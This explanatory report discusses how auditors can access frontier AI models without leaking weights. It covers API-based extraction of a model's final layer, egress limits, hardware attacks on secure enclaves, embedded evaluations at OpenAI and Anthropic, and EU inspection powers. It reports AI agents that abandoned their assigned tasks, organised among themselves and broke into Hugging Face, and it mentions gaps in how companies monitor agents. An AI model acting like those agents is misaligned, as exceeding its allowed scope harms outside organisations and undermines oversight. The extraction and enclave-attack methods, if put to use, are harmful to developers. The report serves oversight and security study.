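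OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined the two features to work out the full list of scores. Recovering the layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two models that were already old. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

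OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defences such as adding noise to the scores or preventing customers from using both features in the same query. They also considered limiting how many scores a customer could learn for each prompt, but a limit based on the model's width would reveal that width.

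The attack reached only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further, because the rest of the model isn't linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. A final layer with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 would hold about 0.8 billion weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. Some later work used distillation instead. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap imitations of OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search.

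A developer therefore shouldn't casually give an auditor the detailed scores it withholds from customers. An enclave wouldn't solve this, since it protects the weights from whoever runs the computer but still delivers the model's outputs to whoever requested them. Schnabl and colleagues list extraction through prompts as a gap in their sealed audits.

### Exporting scores instead of activations

An auditor can avoid most of this risk by finishing her calculation next to the model and exporting only the answer. For 3,000 transcripts, the largest number that Goyal and colleagues used in training their lie detectors, she might export any of the following:

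| What leaves the server | Numbers per transcript | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation from one layer | 8,192 | 49 MB |
| The same activation in compressed form | 256 | 1.5 MB |
| Score from a probe | 1 | 6 KB |

Goyal and colleagues compressed each layer's average activation to 256 numbers before training their detectors, which still caught familiar lies very well. An auditor with a similar question may not need the full activations.

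Full activations are also riskier than their size suggests, because exports from separate audits can be combined. If an auditor exported 3,000 pairs of averages, each pair taken from the two sides of a layer, they would be too few to determine a matrix with 8,192 inputs. Three such audits would provide 9,000 pairs, which could be enough, and a hacker could get them all by stealing files from three different auditing firms. A developer therefore has to track everything it has released about a model as well as check each request.

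Probe scores are much safer, even if the auditor's code is malicious. A hacker could alter the code to output weights disguised as scores, but 6 KB holds only 3,000 two-byte weights. At that rate, stealing a trillion weights would take more than 300 million audits.

This safety leaves the auditor with less flexibility. If a probe scores a batch of honest replies as suspicious, she can't open the activations on her own computer to find out why, or send them to a colleague who doubts her method. Flexibility matters most for unfamiliar faults. Goyal and colleagues' detectors did much worse on new kinds of lie, and an auditor who saw that happen would want to try a different probe, another layer or new training examples.

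She can still do all of this inside the protected system, and repeated attempts involve little data. A hundred sets of scores would come to only 600 KB. Human review slows her down if the developer's staff have to approve every attempt. It would be better to let her experiment freely inside and check only what leaves, which is the purpose of the controlled outlet in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. The developer should also keep the activations inside the system after the audit so that someone else can check her conclusions.

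### Limits on outgoing data

Nobody can review every file perfectly, so a developer can also set an egress limit, which caps the total amount of data that leaves the servers holding the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) illustrates that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. The cap also limits reconstruction from activations. In the example above, the outputs alone were as large as the matrix they revealed.

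A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 GB. Even if a thief captured the entire daily allowance, copying the model would take a long time:

| Daily cap | One byte per weight | One bit per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 125 days |
| 10 MB | 274 years | 34 years |

The last column allows for compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a small model kept most of its ability at about one bit per weight, provided the thief could retrain it afterwards. A somewhat larger model lost more ability but was also retrained much less, so it isn't clear how well such compression would work on a frontier model. A developer can't rule out that it would work, and should set its cap as if the weights were several times smaller.

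A thief who could export 1 GB a day might finish copying the weights before the model became obsolete. A cap of 10 MB a day would almost certainly prevent that, while still letting the auditor export more than 1,600 sets of 3,000 scores every day. But it would rule out exporting the full activations, since even the 49 MB of averages would take five days.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to enforce such caps in hardware, so that the limit holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. They add that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To save bandwidth, developers should put systems that need large amounts of data inside the protected area and process their results there. An auditor's analysis tools are a good example of such systems.

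The cap suits an audit much better than a public chatbot. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions of 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, a chatbot sends out about 3,000 GB a day, or three times the size of the example model. Text compresses better than weights do, which allows a tighter limit, but a popular service would still need one far above 10 MB. A thief hiding weights in network traffic would probably prefer that service to an auditor's connection, which carries much less data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits. The paper recommends combining them with other checks, such as requiring every outgoing message to answer an incoming request.

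A cap on one channel doesn't limit the others. If five auditors each have their own 1 GB allowance and an attacker compromises all of them, the 1,000 days become 200. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, so the developer still needs guards, locked equipment and searches.

### Secrets that fit on a page

These limits protect weights far better than they protect trade secrets. A 500-word page is about 3 KB, so an auditor with a daily allowance of 10 MB could send out more than 3,000 pages a day. Even the 6 KB of probe scores is as much data as two pages of text, which might be enough to describe a valuable training method.

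Carlini and colleagues worked out an even smaller secret, the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a single whole number that would fit in two bytes. OpenAI confirmed that they were right and asked them not to publish it. An auditor could learn another model's width without any attack, by counting the numbers in an activation she had exported. Compressing every activation to 256 numbers would hide the width from people who see only her files, but not from an auditor who can inspect the running model.

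No practical cap could stop a leak of this size, so a developer worried mainly about its training methods has to rely on compartmentalisation and confidentiality agreements.

### Attacks on sealed machines

Egress limits and reviews depend on someone to enforce them. Confidential computing is supposed to work even if the company running the computer is dishonest, but since 2025 researchers have repeatedly shown that such a company can defeat it.

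In September 2025, KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM, which extracted protected data from servers with Intel and AMD chips. The researchers placed a circuit board costing less than 50 euros between the processor and its memory. The attack required brief access to the inside of the server, which a maintenance worker might have, and left no trace. Intel and AMD had used software to fix an earlier attack by the same team, but the researchers think this one exploits a weakness in the hardware design.

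An attack on newer servers followed a month later. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who summarise it in *TEE.fail*, used equipment that cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted the secret key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine. With that key, they could forge the signed record of what an enclave is running. They also passed NVIDIA's check for protected GPUs while running programs without any protection.

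According to an account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes about three minutes and requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outside attacker would struggle to get both, but the company that runs the server already has them.

AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), both say that physical attacks like this one are outside what their technology is meant to stop. AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no software update can change the memory encryption in its current chips. Customers therefore have to choose a host whose building and staff they trust.

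*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that makes a server keep using old data in place of new. An attacker can install it in minutes, and on Intel machines it too allows forged records. Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes how a malicious host can use software alone to read and change protected memory on AMD machines, or to forge their records. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a second attack that exposes data on the same kind of machine.

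A genuine record may not be enough either, because it identifies the software but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In the attacks he studied, a customer checks a legitimate server, but the connection goes to a compromised one. None of the seven methods his team tested for tying the record to the connection prevented this. A developer deceived this way could encrypt its weights correctly and still send them to a thief.

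GPU security is also uncertain. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that protection has to cover the whole system, and NVIDIA's newest systems can encrypt the weights on every link between chips. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of NVIDIA's design, finds it so complex that its guarantees are hard to assess, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for parts of it.

None of these researchers stole a frontier model, and a thief who targeted one would have to get past guards as well as encryption. Enclaves are still useful against ordinary hackers and employees who have a login but can't physically open the server. But the attacks undermine one common argument for relying on enclaves alone. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company and a chipmaker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, but on the Intel and AMD machines in these attacks, the host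 could break them without the chipmaker's help.

### Who can open the server

What a broken enclave puts at risk depends on who is in a position to break it:

| Who runs the machine | What they could gain by breaking the enclave | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The auditor's secret tests, or a forged record for a different model | The auditor and the public |
| The auditor | A copy of the weights | The developer, and the public if the copy spreads |
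| An outside cloud company | All of these | Any of them |

A developer that hosts the audit on its own premises adds little weight exposure, because it already has the weights. But it could deceive the auditor by forging a record that the machine was running the model sold to customers when it was running a better-behaved version. In Google's pilot with Gemini, Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and the machine used Intel's protection, the kind that Chuang and colleagues had broken. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, but an auditor who already distrusted the company would have had little reason to trust the record.

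An outside host has less reason than the developer to fake a good result, but it adds a risk of theft. One of its technicians could accept a bribe to copy the weights, or its government could order it to hand them over. A cap on network traffic wouldn't stop a technician from reading the weights directly from the machine's memory. Once a hostile host had opened a machine holding the weights, the developer couldn't undo the theft by switching to a safer host.

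Many developers already run their models on a cloud company's servers. If the audit takes place in the same data centre, under the same security, the host gains little new opportunity to copy the weights. The auditor also has someone other than the developer to vouch for the machine. The host may not be neutral, since it may also be the developer's business partner, as Microsoft is OpenAI's. But auditing there would add much less risk than sending the weights to a new company chosen only for its independence.

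If the developer hosts the audit, the auditor can look for deception without relying entirely on the chip. She can pick a server at random from those that serve customers, inspect it and put tamper-evident seals on it before the weights are loaded. She can also send the same prompts to the audited model and the public service and compare the replies. A large difference would need an explanation, though a careful developer might cheat by substituting a model that gives similar answers to ordinary questions.

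According to Chuang and colleagues, some users of enclaves have responded to the attacks by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only specific chips they know to be in secure buildings. Audits could adopt both measures, which would bring the security of remote auditing closer to that of a secure room on site. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) already considered the secure room the most secure option in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They thought on-site audits were unfeasible at the time, partly because governments might fear espionage by foreign inspectors and no international body existed to send trusted ones. This is less of an obstacle when a developer invites an auditor from its own country, as OpenAI has since done with METR. For a foreign regulator, a remote audit may still be the only kind available, and its findings will be reliable only if the people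 who can open the server are trustworthy.

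## What embedded evaluators saw and what they could publish

When auditors work in a developer's offices, as some began to do in 2026, the weights can stay on the developer's servers. The developer still has to decide how much confidential information the auditors may see and how much they may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic made those decisions in four arrangements between August and November. Each company showed auditors material that outsiders rarely see, and each kept the right to remove confidential details from the results.

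### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could pursue only seven questions that both sides had agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved in the break-in, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Nobody else outside the company investigated. California's SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", didn't apply, because the law defines them narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

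The researchers therefore had almost entirely outside-the-box access. They couldn't send the main model a prompt, as a customer of a public chatbot can, so they also couldn't record its activations on a new input or fine-tune it.

They still learned a great deal from the records. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises their findings in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. In less than a week, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had given each agent its own task, and nobody had told them to work together, but they set those tasks aside and created their own hierarchy. They reached the files they wanted at Hugging Face and had mostly stopped by the time anyone shut them out. A day earlier, Mowshowitz had covered OpenAI's own technical report, which he thought mostly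 confirmed what people already knew.

An auditor who had the weights but not the records could not have found this out. She could have run the model thousands of times without recreating the conditions in which 700 agents met and organised themselves.

But the records were weaker evidence of why the agents attacked. Many wrote that they wanted to help their peers, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. With access to the model, the researchers could have restarted an agent just before it joined the attack, removed the other agents' requests for help and seen whether it still joined. The three researchers also had only 18 working days between them. Reading all 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would take about 146 eight-hour days, so they must have read a sample or used AI to read most of them.

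OpenAI's right to redact did not prevent a detailed account of the attack. One likely reason is that the findings had little overlap with OpenAI's secrets. The public wanted to know what the agents had done to another company, and the researchers could describe that without explaining how OpenAI trains its models.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish about safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company provides their equipment and workspace, lets them use internal tools, and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Neither article mentions a copy of the weights.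 Employee-like access wouldn't normally include one, since even Anthropic's own staff need a second person's approval to reach the weights.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't simply publish the evidence itself. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Evaluators are meant to see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Even if that effort fully succeeds, the public could still know much less than the evaluators or the company.

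Anthropic's lack of a veto over the evaluators' conclusions matters most when a conclusion is unwelcome. If the evaluators decide that a model is dangerous, Anthropic can't stop them from announcing it. But it may be able to remove some of their reasons, which would make the warning easier to dismiss.

METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Confidentiality makes repeatable tests especially hard to provide, because other researchers can't repeat an analysis without seeing the data.

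### How fast Anthropic's research is going

METR was already assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research when the company made its announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, nearly eight times the effort that went into the Hugging Face investigation. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

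According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so it had no weights or activations to study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the assessment's important limitations. The lack of access matters less for this assessment than for a search for hidden objectives, because activations don't show how quickly a company is improving its models.

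Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

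Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The main estimates were:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| Same analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
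| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Several of METR's findings depended on records and conversations, which no amount of model access could have replaced. The clearest example concerns Anthropic's August risk report, which had public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up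 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two. METR could show this because it had read both versions and Anthropic let it publish the comparison. Redaction rights therefore didn't stop METR from correcting a misleading impression in the company's report.

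METR also learned when Anthropic had made each model available to most of its employees, which can happen long before a public release, or without one. Using training records, it could confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main cause of the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR gave these polls little weight, because a researcher who programs an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for it to run.

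METR's other work inside companies also depended on this kind of access. In exercises at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, METR found new weaknesses in how each company monitored its AI agents.

### What readers can verify

In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic says it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

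METR keeps the right to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. The November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

METR's statements of this kind have varied, which makes them more useful. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read all five redacted passages and judged that revealing them would harm the company somewhat without much improving the public's understanding, though it had a reservation about one. It also corrected the reasons Anthropic had given for two of the redactions. One passage marked as intellectual property was merely commercially sensitive, and another protected the company's operational security as well as public safety. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to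 March 2026)*, which covered several companies, stated that it omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers of the November assessment therefore had good reason to take its much stronger warning seriously.

For example, suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic's research has or hasn't doubled in speed. The published evidence is 1.5 times as likely if it has doubled as if it hasn't, so her odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60%. METR starts from the same odds, also sees unpublished evidence, and reports 80%, or 4:1. If the published and unpublished evidence are independent, METR must have treated the unpublished evidence as about 2.7 times (4 divided by 1.5) as likely if the speed has doubled.

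The rule lets the reader know that something besides the published evidence moved the estimate, so she is less likely to conclude that METR misread that evidence. She may be able to work out how far the estimate moved, but she can't check whether 2.7 was the right number. If the hidden evidence favoured neither answer, the probability should have stayed at 60%. Being unable to check is a serious limitation in the Anthropic case, where METR and Anthropic's own researchers found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

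Some of the assessment is easier to check, because the risk report is public and outsiders can make their own estimates from released models' scores. But the unreleased models affected one of the most important judgements, because they made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible than a single jump. An outsider who repeats the analysis with only public models may get a different answer and not know whether METR made a mistake or had better data. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

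The rule also depends on what METR considers important. In its May report, METR called this a subjective judgement and disclosed that some interesting supporting details were left out without any note. A reader might have considered one of those details important. Some of the November redactions were also hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

A company can also influence a report without redacting anything, by not showing the auditor a document. METR cannot disclose anything about a document it doesn't know exists. For the May report, METR let participating companies withdraw silently, so the public might never find out if one did. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced that decision. Doubts about METR's independence matter more when the evidence is hidden, because readers must rely more on their trust in METR.

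### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the fourth in detail:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
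|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, debugging and alignment | Model internals, through its own interpretability tools |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Replies from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
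| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks, starting in early December, and hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027. The work takes place in an environment that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI doesn't have to hand over a copy of the weights for any of these tasks. None of the four evaluators has had time to finish its assessment, so the terms are the only evidence so far of how useful the arrangement will be.

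Only Goodfire's description explicitly includes model internals, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it would do less to help the public judge them. Apollo may also use activations, which it has asked for in the past, but the published description of its access doesn't guarantee them.

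Within its assignment, METR can set its own priorities for the selected training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This is a clear improvement on August's seven fixed questions, and this time METR can also query the checkpoints.

Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from either report. Transluce controls the text of its own report but must let OpenAI read it before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

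Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a much tighter restriction than a right to redact. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception reliably in two released models but miss most of it in an internal one. It could publish only the reassuring result. Even if it mentioned the restriction, readers couldn't tell whether the missing result was good or bad. The restriction also covers models in internal testing, the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

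OpenAI's safeguard is to send the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore act on an alarming result even if the public never hears of it. Transluce can also appeal to it in disputes over access or redactions. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so its involvement won't reassure people who doubt that OpenAI can supervise itself.

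Transluce will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This partly fills the gap in METR's rule, because readers will learn about evidence Transluce was refused, as well as evidence it saw but couldn't publish.

Several critics think the arrangement breaks Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is too narrow. By her reading, only two of the four can really talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz also considers the pledge unmet and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

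OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements could be true without resolving the complaint. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has little reason to play down its own access, says the access they provide is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but accepted less seven weeks later. The first phase does not fulfil OpenAI's pledge, though the company may still do so later.

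### What employees may tell an assessor

Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors are missing. An engineer may mention a document that an assessor could not have requested because she didn't suspect it existed.

Under Apollo's terms, its assessors can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

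Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that her team had rewarded a model for reasoning that merely looked honest, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could look for proof in the training records, if its agreed access covered them. If it found none, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

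Requiring some confirmation is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts, but a careful auditor would check her claim anyway. The rule mainly lets OpenAI keep an uncorroborated claim out of the report, even if several employees independently told Apollo the same thing, unless Apollo can count their agreement as proof.

An employee might also ignore the agreed channels. Suppose a researcher gives METR confidential information without permission, and the company dismisses her.

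The company could argue that agreeing to show METR some information doesn't let employees decide what else to show it. If the company tolerated such sharing, it would lose track of who knew its secrets and weaken its legal claim to them. METR's good intentions wouldn't change this, and its security incidents earlier in the year show that even a careful recipient adds some risk.

The researcher could reply that an evaluator who hears only from approved employees will tend to learn what the company wants to show. Telling a nonprofit that handles several developers' secrets is also much less harmful than telling a competitor or posting the information online. The company's case is stronger if she shared a valuable training method, and hers is stronger if she shared evidence that the company had misled its evaluators.

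The US immunity for whistleblowers probably wouldn't help her, because METR is neither a government agency nor a law firm. Even a justified dismissal could discourage other employees from approaching evaluators with legitimate concerns. OpenAI's approval system for Apollo gives OpenAI employees a safer way to talk to evaluators, but someone who wants to report her managers may not want OpenAI to know.

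### Wide viewing and narrow publication

Both companies have let a few auditors see much more than before, on condition that the public sees only part of the evidence. This arrangement has worked better for some questions than for others.

The Hugging Face investigation produced a detailed public account because the researchers could describe the agents' behaviour without revealing much about how OpenAI built them. The assessment of Anthropic's research was harder to publish because the evidence consisted largely of trade secrets. A full explanation of why Anthropic's research has become faster would also tell competitors how to speed up their own. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the missing details had commercial value and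 might help rivals accelerate. The concern about rivals is also a safety argument if one thinks AI development is already moving too quickly.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, argues for publishing more because nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The study of how humans might lose control of AI is very young. It has no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential because the accounting rules she applies are public and well tested. An AI auditor often has to decide for herself what the evidence means, and other researchers can't correct her mistakes or improve her methods if they never see that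 evidence.

METR's November assessment shows that limited publication can still be useful. NPR reports that it raised concerns about how close AI companies are to automating their own research, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. The public learned that an outside group had examined Anthropic's records and thought the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It would have learned much less from Anthropic's own sentence about a factor of two. The redactions protected Anthropic's secrets, but they also mean that readers must rely on METR's judgment for much of the assessment.

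Auditors could let others check some of that testimony without publishing the secrets immediately. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and report whether she reached the same conclusion. The developer could also agree to review each redaction after a year, since many training methods lose their value as rivals discover them. If the auditor published a hash of the unredacted report on the first day, readers could later confirm that nobody had changed it. But a warning might require action within weeks, and readers would still have to wait a year to judge it.

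## Who sets the depth of access and who bears the loss from a leak

Under the voluntary agreements of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much access evaluators had. A published standard could instead set the depth of access in advance, or a law could require it. Whether access is voluntary also affects who should pay if an audit leaks the weights. A developer that agrees to an audit has accepted the risk, but one that is required to allow it can reasonably ask whoever ordered the audit to cover the loss.

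### The Commission's power to examine a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model if the information it has requested isn't enough to show whether the developer complies with the Act. The office can also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

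The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), mention weights, although the article itself doesn't. Since 10 August, the Commission has been able to request the weights, the servers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may include everything the developer's employees can reach, and more. A developer could argue in court that an implementing regulation can't add weights to a law that names only source code. The Commission could reply that the law's phrase "further appropriate technical means" already covers them.

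The regulation also doesn't specify whether access to weights means receiving a copy. *Article 78* of the Act suggests leaving them on the developer's servers. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. If the Commission could answer its question on the developer's servers, it would struggle to justify taking a copy. But "adequate" is not a measurable level of security, and these rules don't require the Commission's computers to withstand the same attackers as the developer's.

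The Commission can also order a developer to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This protects secret tests from a developer that might train on them. But if the weights later appeared online, the missing log might have been the best evidence of whether they leaked through the Commission's connection. Recording only the amount of data sent out would avoid most of this problem. It would reveal nothing about the tests, and a total of a few megabytes would show that nobody had copied a terabyte file over that connection.

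Trade secrets could also spread through people who read the Commission's case files. If the Commission opens proceedings against a developer, that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, including documents from other companies. They are not allowed to share the contents with the developer, and they must inform the Commission if they join it or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end. But they will still remember what they read when they change jobs, as members of a merger's clean team do.

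A developer that refuses access could be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. If it valued its weights at $10 billion, paying the fine would be cheaper than giving access only if it expected access to carry more than a 15% chance of theft. Even if it paid, the Commission could still restrict its sales in Europe.

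### How the Commission has used its powers

The prospect that the European Commission could compel access affected negotiations before August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI offering access while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

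On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators. Because developers must answer to the same regulator on both security and access, it is harder for them to use one as an excuse for neglecting the other.

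In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins at other organisations, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. By late November, the office had asked both companies for more information, including on reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from three civil society groups urged the EU to move to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

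All the steps reported so far are requests for information. The European Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92, so its power to demand weights remains untested. This is partly deliberate policy, since the Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as its first tool of choice.

The AI Act may also fail to cover the models that most worry auditors. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could answer that it doesn't apply to a test that breaks into a real company. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a model that customers use but not the more capable one that the developer is still testing.

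### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators should receive, which can include activations, gradients, the raw scores behind each token, the model's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. In return, evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

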